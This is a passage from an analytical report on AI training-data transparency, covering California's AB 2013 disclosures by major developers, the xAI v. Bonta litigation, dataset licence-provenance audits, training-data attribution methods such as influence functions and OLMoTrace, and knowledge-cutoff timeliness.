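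The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets in twelve categories, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists. Some look useful for auditing model behaviour. Developers must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and why they cleaned or modified the data. They may also explain what they needed synthetic data for. California requires most of these explanations, whereas the metrics for the EU summaries deduct points for similar ones when they appear in the wrong field.

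The law requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets, which undoes much of this. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the bill originally required "a description" of them. After opponents objected that the bill gave trade secrets too little protection and left key terms vague, legislators settled for a summary, and later let developers give the number of data points as a range. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that the statute does not define how much detail is enough.

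According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), a state Assembly committee worried instead that, with no set format, developers might write disclosures too technical for the public to follow. The largest developers' disclosures have not been too technical.

### OpenAI's twelve answers

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words and covers all the company's systems at once. Goodwin finds that it touches on every category. The table gives the substance of each answer, what it leaves out, and how far an outsider could check it.

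| Category | OpenAI's answer | What it leaves out | Checkable from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | public data, partners' data, material from users, trainers and researchers | any named dataset, website or partner | partly, from announced deals |
| Purpose of the datasets | to help its systems understand language and the world | anything specific to OpenAI | no |
| Number of data points | trillions of tokens | how many trillions, and for which system | no |
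| Types of data | text, images, audio, audiovisual content | the proportions | partly, by using the models |
| Copyright, trademark, patent | some data "may be protected by copyright", some is in the public domain | how much of each; trademarks and patents | partly, if a model reproduces protected text |
| Purchased or licensed | data from partners | whether OpenAI paid or took a licence | partly, from announced deals |
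| Personal information | some data may include it | whether it does | partly, if a model reveals some |
| Aggregate consumer information | some data may include it | whether it does | no |
| Cleaning and its purpose | steps to reduce personal information; techniques to improve performance and accuracy | which techniques, and what they removed | no |
| Collection period | from about 2018, and continuing | dates for any one dataset | partly |
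| First use | 2021 | which dataset and which system | partly, from OpenAI's own publications |
| Synthetic data | yes | which model generated it, and why | no |

An evaluator who checked only whether each category had an answer could give this 12 out of 12. A stricter evaluator might deduct half a point for omitting trademarks and patents and another half for omitting payment and licences, which would still leave 11 out of 12, or 92%.

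The answers would also do well on correctness, because most of them could hardly be wrong. Even if an auditor could search the whole corpus for home addresses, OpenAI's statement that its data "may include" personal information would be true whether the search found ten million or none.

Specific disclosures are easier for outsiders to question. OpenAI says it first used its datasets in 2021, but it published GPT-3, which was trained on web text and books, in 2020. The date presumably covers only the systems that fall under the law, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Omitting the year would have avoided the question, so a developer worried about mistakes has a good reason to be vague.

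### Anthropic's longer document

Anthropic numbers its answers by category and adds context. Shen and colleagues compared the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and consider Anthropic's the most detailed. For instance, Anthropic mentions a general-purpose web crawler, whereas OpenAI does not describe how it collects public data.

More text did not always mean a better answer. Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, goes through the document item by item:

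- **Size.** Anthropic writes of "billions of tokens". Johnston thinks this is too low by four to six orders of magnitude, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Four is plausible, as 15 trillion is 15,000 billion. Six would put the corpus in the quadrillions, which is hard to believe.
- **Collection period.** Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card, the report that it publishes with a new model. Johnston looked in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 and found no collection period.
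- **First use.** Johnston found no date in the disclosure or in the card.
- **Consumer information.** The data may include it "to the extent such information is present" in the sources. This is true of any dataset.

OpenAI at least gives a year for both date categories, so its few paragraphs could score higher on a simple checklist than Anthropic's much longer document.

Johnston also suspects that Anthropic left things out, but the evidence for this is weaker. Anthropic bought and scanned printed books on a large scale, while its disclosure describes web data and data from commercial arrangements with third parties. But Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* lists "physical texts" among the third-party datasets it acquired, so the company may count the books there. Johnston also wonders why the disclosure doesn't list audio as a type of data when Claude has a voice mode. Anthropic's Transparency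 Hub describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as taking text, "including voice dictation", and images. That would be consistent with a separate program turning speech into text before Claude receives it.

The public learned from litigation that some books came from pirate libraries. In its disclosure, Anthropic acknowledges only that its data may include material covered by other people's intellectual property rights. A court could establish where the books came from because it could make the company produce its records, a power that readers of the disclosure don't have.

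The title of Johnston's article refers to a result from Pangram, a program for detecting AI-written text, which classified the whole disclosure as AI-generated. This would matter little if the disclosure were informative, but a small experiment in the same article suggests it isn't. Johnston gave Claude the text of the statute and asked it to write a disclosure for an imaginary company that follows standard industry practice and wants to stay as vague as possible. The drafts resembled Anthropic's real disclosure, and some phrases were nearly identical. Johnston doesn't report how many drafts there were, and Claude may have known what such documents look like. But if a writer who has never seen a company's data can produce much the same disclosure, readers can't learn much about the data from it.

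### Statements about a company and statements about a model

Google posted one short statement for all of its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini, as Shen and colleagues report. It is firmer than OpenAI's on one point. Some of Google's datasets do include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", although "and/or" leaves it unclear which. xAI's California disclosure also names only broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

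Smaller developers have followed the same approach. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says the purpose of the datasets is to further the company's mission to build models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". The purpose category might have been the most helpful one for auditing model behaviour, but developers have used it for advertising copy.

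Like the EU grades, company-wide statements also don't let a reader tell a company's models apart. Stanford researchers encountered a similar problem with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The first edition, in 2023, had ten indicators about data. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a long passage from Anthropic about how its crawler behaves, then notes that the passage doesn't clarify the specific sources of data for Claude 4. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that training data was among the most opaque subjects in that edition, especially how developers acquire data and what characteristics it has.

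### Matching the disclosure to the aim

Shen and colleagues argue that vague answers are only part of the trouble. Even a good answer to AB 2013's questions would often be the wrong kind of information for what legislators wanted to achieve. They call this the specification gap, and they sort disclosures into levels to show it:

- **1a, dataset information:** size, kinds of source, processing, and whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material
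- **1b, supply chain information:** who collected, sold and labelled the data, under which licences and for what pay
- **2a, membership access:** a service that answers yes or no when somebody submits a document and asks whether it is in the corpus
- **2b, subset access:** a sample or some other part of the data
- **2c, full access:** all the data used for at least one component of training or testing

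They then work out the lowest level that would serve each aim. The table shows some of their results.

| Aim | Lowest sufficient level | How anyone could verify the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether a corpus contains personal information | 1a and 1b | regulators inspect the data, or rely on complaints |
| Find out whether one's own name and likeness are in it | 2a | users can try to make the model reveal them, but a failure proves nothing |
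| Find out whether one's own copyrighted work is in it | 2a | only with access to the data |
| Know what a developer did to improve data quality | 1a and 1b | regulators inspect the source code |
| Know whether the data represents a population | 2b or 2c | no method given |
| Know whether particular test questions were in the training data | 2a | benchmark results may give hints |
| Choose a product whose developer pays data workers fairly | 1b | consumers currently cannot |

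AB 2013 requires most of 1a and some of 1b, but no law that Shen and colleagues examined requires 2a. A novelist therefore cannot learn from the Californian or European documents whether OpenAI used her books, even if the company fills them in completely.

A later California bill would go further. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would require developers either to publish a list of the registered copyrighted works in their training data or to give copyright owners a way to request a list of their own works. This requirement is close to 2a. Industry groups oppose the bill, as does the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that an OpenAI representative urged lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their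 works are in a training set.

### Representative data and unbiased models

People often want to know about data quality because they want a model that treats them fairly. Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair treatment.

Their reason is that developers' decisions during training can outweigh the composition of the data. Suppose a model will serve equal numbers of English and Welsh speakers, but is trained on 900 English examples and 100 Welsh ones. The developer can count each Welsh example nine times as heavily, which gives both languages the same total weight. The dataset is still unrepresentative, but the model may now serve both groups reasonably well.

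This example shows that representative data isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either. A developer with 500 examples in each language could give each Welsh example a ninth of the weight of an English one and end up with a model that performs poorly in Welsh. A perfectly representative sample of what people write also contains their prejudices, at the same rate as they occur in that writing.

The composition of the data still matters when a developer reweights it. A hundred Welsh examples counted nine times each do not contain the vocabulary of 900 different ones, and no weight helps a group that is missing altogether. As with the EU summaries, a developer may not have to disclose the weights. They might come under data processing, at level 1a, if the developer applies them while preparing the data, but no current transparency requirement covers them if the training algorithm applies them.

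Will Orr raises a related objection to the summaries, that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there. For example, the large companies run their own crawlers, and nobody outside knows how those crawlers find and prioritise new pages. Research on crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr adds that dataset documentation tends to turn a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story, so readers never see which decisions could have gone another way.

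AB 2013 does require some reasons, so this complaint is partly about the companies' answers. Requiring longer answers would not be enough to fix the problem, because a company that has to explain a choice two years later will tend to give a reason that sounds good. Notes that engineers made at the time of the decision would be better evidence, but neither California nor the EU requires anyone to publish them.

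### Testing whether a text was in the corpus

An outsider who distrusts a disclosure and can't see the data can still question the model. Membership inference is the attempt to work out, from a model's behaviour, whether a given item was in its training set. It relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the text it trained on. For a text of *n* tokens, a simple test computes

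score = (1/*n*) × Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

which is higher the less the text surprises the model. The tester then compares this with the scores of similar texts that were certainly not in the training set. An unusually high score suggests that the model has trained on the text.

A high score for a single document is weak evidence that the model trained on it. Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 of its articles on a model that trained on 100 of them, and the test flags 80% of the articles in the training set and 5% of the others. It will flag 80 articles correctly and 495 wrongly, so only 14% of the 575 flagged articles were in the training data.

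The newspaper can say more about the collection as a whole. If the model had trained on none of its articles, the test should have flagged about 500, give or take 22. An excess of 75 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But this depends on the 5% false-alarm rate being right. If the true rate were 6%, the newspaper should expect 600 flags with no training at all, and the excess would no longer be evidence of training. The rate is hard to establish because it requires texts that resemble the articles in every way except that the model never trained on them. Articles published after the model's release meet the second condition, but they cover new events, and a test may detect that difference instead of whether the model trained on them.

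It can also be unclear what counts as being in the training set. A famous paragraph may appear on hundreds of websites, so a model can reproduce it even if its developer never trained it on the original book. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ken Liu and colleagues in which language models completed passages word for word although no sequence of words from those passages was in their training data. The models had pieced the passages together from fragments. A model's failure to reproduce a text is also weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data, since models can memorise material that nobody manages to extract.

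Membership inference can give statistical evidence that a developer used a particular collection, but it can't show that the developer's list is complete, because the tester has to know what to test for. It also can't be used to check claims about consent, licences or the pay of data workers, because these can't be inferred from a model's predictions.

Writers and publishers can improve their chances of detecting whether a model was trained on their work by hiding a unique random string in a web page beforehand. If the model later predicts that string unusually well, this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Developers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the corpus before training and later prove that they trained only on data that matches it. Shen and colleagues list both methods as directions for research. However, a developer might filter out the strings, and a fingerprint matches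 only exact copies, so changing a comma would break the match.

### Who would enforce it

AB 2013 does not name an enforcer or set a penalty. Its supporters expect the state attorney general to enforce it under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far below the EU's maximum fine. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement.

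Private lawsuits are unlikely to make developers comply. A person who sues under the Unfair Competition Law must show a financial loss from the failure to disclose, which is harder than showing a loss from the use of their work, and cannot collect penalties. A company that discloses fully may also give evidence to people with much larger copyright claims. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

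They compare this with American food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often hold up as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the authorities later stopped checking random samples. Food labels are also easier to check than training-data disclosures, because anyone can buy a carton of juice and have a laboratory measure its vitamin C, but outsiders can't buy a copy of OpenAI's corpus to test.

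Even accurate disclosures might not change what companies do, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. If every capable model was trained on most of the public web, a customer who dislikes the practice has no alternative. Companies may also protect themselves by disclosing too much. After the United States made sesame a declared allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because manufacturers were less likely to get into trouble for declaring sesame than for failing to declare it. Saying that training data "may include" personal information protects a company in the same way.

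### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing the law. It argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes from the complaint. Forcing a company to reveal them would amount to taking its property, contrary to the Fifth Amendment. xAI also considers the law too vague, and a form of compelled speech that violates the First Amendment.

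PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes the complaint's example of the harm: if OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, it would almost certainly acquire that dataset too. This argument is fair for a named dataset that rivals could buy, but weak for "public internet data", which every rival already uses. California's lawyers reply that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to publish. They also say the summaries help people compare systems and assess where a system's biases may come from.

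The existing disclosures weaken both sides' arguments. California has to defend documents like OpenAI's as useful, although nobody could use them to trace a bias to its source. xAI has posted a disclosure of its own, which makes it harder to explain what secrets such documents reveal. Its stronger argument is about what California might demand next, because the statute's list is open-ended ("including, but not limited to") and a summary detailed enough to help an auditor would also be more useful to a competitor.

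On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in May, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In July, the Knight Institute filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (Knight Institute, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

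At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is considering only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI for now, so even a ruling for California would not settle the constitutional questions or how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

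## Provenance: where a dataset came from and which data shaped an output

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's answers against its corpus, but they can check the documentation of public datasets against the originals. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers, has done this on a large scale. Its 2023 paper, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues), traced each of the 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections back to the people who made it.

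Information about a dataset is often lost when people repackage it. Suppose a university group writes questions about Wikipedia articles and releases them for non-commercial use. Another group merges them with hundreds of other datasets (the Flan Collection contains 450), and a volunteer uploads the result to a hosting site. Whoever fills in the licence field there may never have seen the original terms.

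### Tracing 1,858 datasets

For each dataset, Mahari and colleagues gathered every licence they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that linked research papers to code and data), in the academic paper, and in the collection itself. An annotator then looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had given to the data. A licence for the accompanying code did not count, and a Hugging Face label counted only if the makers had uploaded it. If the annotator found no such licence, the dataset was recorded as "unspecified". The team then sorted the licences into those that allow commercial use, only non-commercial use or only academic use, and used the strictest if a dataset had several.

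The table compares the three sites' labels with the makers' own licences, using the team's published counts. A label matches if it falls in the same category of permitted use as the maker's licence.

| Site | Datasets with a licence label | Labels that matched | Restricted datasets labelled as open to commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 519 (28%) | 349 (67%) | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 569 (31%) | 260 (46%) | 122 |
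| Papers with Code | 559 (30%) | 478 (86%) | 7 |

Of the three sites, Hugging Face had the least reliable licence labels, and Papers with Code's were right nearly twice as often. An evaluator who counted only filled-in licence fields would rate the three sites almost equally, with Hugging Face slightly ahead.

Nobody could have found this out from a Hugging Face page alone, and a wrong licence would still get a perfect score on correctness metrics like those for the EU summaries.

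Most of the wrong labels were too permissive. Hugging Face had labels for 394 datasets for which the annotators also found the makers' own licence. The label disagreed with that licence for 134 datasets, and it was too permissive for 124 of them. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistake a project's code licence for its data licence. GitHub's labels fit this explanation, because all 519 allowed commercial use, as open-source software licences generally do.

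The study counted missing labels as wrong when it found that 66% of Hugging Face licences were in the wrong category. The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), reports error rates of more than 50%, but among datasets that had a label, only those on Hugging Face had an error rate that high.

Five large collections also supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, so the percentages mostly describe those five. One of them, CommitPackFT, covers 278 languages, presumably almost all programming languages. It counts as 277 datasets, so a single labelling decision about it could count hundreds of times.

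A label counts as "correct" if it agrees with what the dataset's makers stated. The makers may not own the text they compiled, so the licence they stated could also be wrong. The team still found no licence for 570 datasets (31%). It is hard to know whether the makers of those datasets forgot to choose one or deliberately imposed no conditions.

### What the audit found out about the data

A file's licence doesn't affect what a model learns from it, so correcting all 122 of those Hugging Face labels would improve the documentation but wouldn't help an auditor understand how a model trained on the data behaves.

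Other parts of the audit are more relevant to model behaviour. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find where the text in each dataset came from. Wikipedia was the most common source, used in about 15% of datasets, while 7% used unidentified web pages. MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* reports that nearly all the makers were in the global north. Mahari gives the example of a Turkish dataset written mainly by people in the United States and China, which might contain nothing of cultural significance in Turkey. A list of the dataset's languages would not show whether it does.

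The audit also recorded which datasets were synthetic and might therefore pass on another model's traits. About 45% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use were synthetic, compared with about 13% of the rest. The difference is partly due to the team counting OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms are a contract and may not bind third parties.

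### Tracing the websites

The group's next audit examined the websites behind three large pretraining corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied about 14,000 web domains, including the largest sources in each corpus and a random sample of 10,000. They used an internet archive to track how each site's terms of service and robots.txt file changed between January 2016 and April 2024. Site owners use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages.

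In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites whose robots.txt completely barred at least one of the main AI or web-archive crawlers. By April 2024, the share was between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% over the same period. Terms of service restricted about half of all tokens.

The two kinds of rules often contradicted each other, so there may be no single original statement to compare the documentation with. This makes consistency harder to judge than it was for the fine-tuning datasets. The rules can also change after a page is collected. The pages in C4 come from an April 2019 crawl, so a developer could truthfully write that a page was unrestricted then, even if the site has since banned every AI crawler.

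Websites also restrict some companies' crawlers more than others. Among C4's largest sources, sites supplying 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI's crawlers, while sites supplying only 4.1% barred Meta's. Both companies could truthfully write that their crawlers obey robots.txt and still have collected quite different data, so an auditor could not detect the difference from that statement alone.

The Data Provenance Initiative has since extended its work to speech and video datasets. Other researchers have tried to trace licences from datasets through models to the software that uses them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) collected information on 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models, and linked the most popular ones to nearly 140,000 software projects.

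The main obstacle is that few developers name their data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face listed a training dataset, and that 96.5% of the 3,338 datasets it checked had no licence file. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether developers who name their data follow licences better or worse than those who don't. Comparing documents with their originals therefore works only for developers who have already disclosed something specific.

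### Provenance in databases

These audits treat provenance as a dataset's history. Database researchers also use the word in a much more exact sense, for the parts of a database that produced a particular answer. Buneman and Tan, in *Why and Where*, a paper they wrote with Sanjeev Khanna, distinguish two kinds:

- **Why-provenance:** the source data that influenced whether a result exists
- **Where-provenance:** the places in the source from which the database extracted a value

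Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added how-provenance, which records how the source rows combined to produce the result.

Suppose a database has a table of websites and a table of documents.

| Row | Site | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Alpha | CC BY |
| s2 | Beta | All rights reserved |

| Row | Site | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | Alpha | medicine |
| d2 | Alpha | medicine |
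| d3 | Beta | medicine |
| d4 | Beta | cooking |

To find which licences apply to the medical documents, a database matches each document to its site, keeps the medical ones, and lists each licence once. It can also list exactly which rows produced each result.

| Result | Why | How | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY | {s1, d1} or {s1, d2} | s1 × d1 + s1 × d2 | licence cell of s1 |
| All rights reserved | {s2, d3} | s2 × d3 | licence cell of s2 |

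Each set in the "why" column is enough to produce the result by itself. In the "how" column, multiplication means the database used two rows together, and addition means there was more than one way to get the result. Row d4 contributed to neither result, so it does not appear.

The how-provenance also shows how deleting a row would change the results, without running the query again. In each expression, 1 stands for a row that stays and 0 for a row that is deleted. Without d1, the first expression is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so "CC BY" remains in the results. Without s1, it is 0, so "CC BY" disappears.

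A plain list of contributing rows is not enough to determine which results remain after a row is deleted. Green and colleagues give an example in which the same two rows, r and s, contribute to two results. The how-provenance of the first result is 2s² + rs, and that of the second is 2r² + rs. Deleting r sets it to zero in both expressions. The first result remains because its expression becomes 2s², while the second disappears because its expression becomes zero.

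Even in a database, provenance depends on how the query is written. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) shows that two queries with identical results can have different where-provenance. In the example above, a query could copy the name "Alpha" from either table and print the same word.

### Why this fails for a trained model

A database query uses a few rows and ignores the rest. Training a language model mixes everything together. At each step, training adjusts the parameters by

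new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the current batch

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the batch, and the gradient gives the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the loss fastest. A batch can change every parameter. The next gradient then depends on those changed parameters, so a document that appears early in training affects what the model learns from all the later ones.

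A complete list of the documents that contributed to a model's answer would usually be the whole training corpus. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, whose training data is public, that is 3.2 billion documents. Where-provenance, which traces a value to the cell it was copied from, doesn't apply because the model generates each word from probabilities. The how-provenance would be the entire training run, and the only exact way to find out how the answer would change without a particular document is to retrain the model without it.

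### Estimating the effect of removing an item

Training-data attribution tries to estimate this effect without retraining the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as estimating how a model's output would change if somebody removed a training example or gave it a different weight. Influence functions are the classic method. They work roughly like this:

1. Choose a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as how likely the model is to give a certain answer. Call it φ.
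2. Calculate how the training item pulls on the parameters, which is the gradient of its loss.
3. Work out how far the parameters would move if that pull disappeared, given how strongly the other training items hold them in place.
4. Calculate how much φ would change if the parameters moved that far.

For a corpus of n items, the estimate is

change in φ after removing item z ≈ (1/n) × ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

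Here ∇L(z) is the item's gradient, ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour, and H is the Hessian, a table describing how the average loss curves around the trained parameters.

The estimate can be wrong, for example, for a model with one parameter that learns the average of its training values. If those values are 2, 4 and 9, the model predicts 5. Without the 9 it would predict 3, so the true effect of removing the 9 is −2. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula gives −4/3, or about −1.33.

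The estimate is a third too small because the formula measures the effect of a tiny change in the item's weight and assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. With 1,000 values, the error would be only 0.1%. Removing one document from a huge corpus is a tiny change, but removing a whole source isn't.

In *Concept Influence* (2026), φ can be any measure of behaviour that changes smoothly with the parameters, including an average over many prompts rather than a single answer. An auditor could use such an average to find, for example, the data that makes a model flatter people.

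The calculation is much harder for language models. A model with 3 billion parameters would have a Hessian with 9 × 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods rely on approximations. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for instance, compresses the gradients to save storage. MAGIC instead differentiates backwards through the entire training run, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains. This avoids assuming that the finished model has reached a single best set of parameters, but explaining many outputs this way takes a lot of computation.

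### Searching for the same words

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, doesn't estimate effects at all. It searches the training data for the words in the model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence or line.
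2. Keep the least ordinary ones. The program multiplies together how common each token is, and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more credit for sharing rare words.

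The program can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds because its index already lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order, so looking up a phrase is a bit like finding a word in a dictionary.

OLMoTrace finds exact matches for a model's output in its training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it. In one of their examples, a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool shows ten documents with those words. The model would presumably still produce this statement if any one of those documents had been missing from its training data.

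A document can also shape an output without sharing any long phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables, which breaks up the matching text. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was 30 to 45 percentage points worse than another method at ranking the true source near the top. An auditor using it would have the same trouble with paraphrases and translations.

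### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Researchers can check attribution methods by retraining models, usually with a test called the linear datamodeling score. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) calculates it by training a new model on each of 100 random halves of the training data. For each half, the attribution method predicts the model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the items in that half. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the predicted ranking of the 100 models and the real one. A score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

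Chance in the training process limits how high the score can go. Two models trained on the same data will differ if their parameters start from different random values or the data arrives in a different order. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compare the variance due to chance with the variance due to which half of the data the model saw. If the first is λ times the second, and researchers average R training runs for each half, then

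measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The table uses their median values of λ to work out the highest correlation that a perfect attribution method could get.

| Model and data | λ | Maximum with 1 run per half | Maximum with 5 runs per half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT on QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

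So a low score does not always reflect a flaw in the attribution method. The image result also complicates explaining the output of one particular model. Chance affected a typical output more than the choice of which half of the images to train on did, so part of the true explanation may be chance in the training run. Language models did better, at least the small ones in this test.

Attribution scores have a different problem when items work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case with four groups of training data, A, B, C and D. A behaviour appears only if the model trains on at least one of A and B, and at least one of C and D. In how-provenance notation, this is (A + B) × (C + D).

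If a researcher removes any one of the four groups of training data (A, B, C and D), the behaviour doesn't change, so each group seems irrelevant. But if the researcher removes A and B together, the behaviour disappears. Training on A and C, or on B and D, produces the behaviour, while training on A and B, or on C and D, does not. Adding up individual scores for the groups can't explain these results. The sums A + C and B + D would both have to be higher than A + B and C + D, which is impossible because the two pairs of sums have the same combined total.

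*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that redundancy makes attribution worse. This is probably a common problem, because real corpora contain a lot of duplicated and overlapping text. In the retraining experiments in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, predictions that added up individual effects scored about 0.34 in one comparison and 0.03 in another.

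One attribution method did outperform text matching in a retraining experiment. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained a model from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 training samples that its method, DABGO, ranked as most important for a passage. The retrained models predicted the passage worse than models retrained without the samples picked by BM25, a text-matching method. This suggests that DABGO detects more than shared words. However, the experiment covered only four passages, and even 100 samples were only 0.6% of the training data.

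All these tests use small models because retraining takes so much compute. Training five times on each of a hundred halves takes 500 runs. Vary and colleagues can estimate the same score with two to five times fewer, which helps with GPT-2, but that still leaves at least 100 runs, far too many for a frontier model. The GPT-2 experiments in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* also start from a pretrained model and change only the fine-tuning data, so good results there would not show that a method can trace an output to the right pages in a pretraining corpus.

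### A source record and a causal account

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. A correct source record might show an auditor which medical dataset the developer used in fine-tuning, who wrote it, and whether a model generated it. An auditor with access to the data could also search it for the dose and perhaps find it in seven documents. Some teams searched training data in this way in an auditing experiment described later. But the chatbot might have given the same answer without those documents, because it had learned the dose from a paraphrase or because reinforcement learning had rewarded confident answers.

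A causal account of how a training example shaped an output has to include what the model would have done without that example. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) traces which internal features a training example and an output share, and what happens when researchers alter those features. This can show how the model produces the answer now, but a model retrained without the example might form different features and still give the same answer.

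*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive use is explanation. For now, an auditor should probably treat attribution scores and OLMoTrace's matches as a way to choose which data to test. The EU template and California's AB 2013 require neither.

A developer could run the test itself at the fine-tuning stage, which is much cheaper than pretraining. It would fine-tune the same pretrained model several times with the medical dataset and several times without it, because results vary by chance, then compare how often the resulting chatbots recommend a dangerous dose. A regulator could ask for this experiment too, but it would need to know which dataset to remove. It could get the name from a correct and specific source record, but not from an entry like "data from partners".

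## Timeliness: stated and actual knowledge cutoffs

Developers that refuse to name their datasets usually still publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which they say a model has no training data. Unlike an entry such as "data from partners", which can hardly be wrong, a cutoff can be tested by anyone who can use the model, by asking about events before and after the date. Of all the fields in training-data documentation, it is probably the one from which an auditor is most likely to learn something about the model's behaviour.

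### How fast a fact goes out of date

The age of a fact matters only in relation to how long the fact stays true. The usual formula for this comes from Ballou, Wang and colleagues (1994), in *Modeling Information Manufacturing Systems to Determine Information Product Quality*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1998:

timeliness = max(1 − currency / shelf life, 0)^s

Shelf life is how long the fact stays valid. Currency, confusingly, is higher for older data. It is the fact's age when it reaches the user:

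currency = delivery time − input time + age at input

The exponent s sets how sharply the score falls, and is 1 in the example below.

Suppose a developer collects web pages in January 2026 and someone asks the finished model a question in September. A page that was new when the developer collected it has a currency of 8 months, and a page that was already two years old has a currency of 32 months.

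| Fact | Shelf life | Timeliness, page new when collected | Timeliness, page two years old when collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mortgage rate | 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| Income tax threshold | 12 months | 0.33 | 0 |
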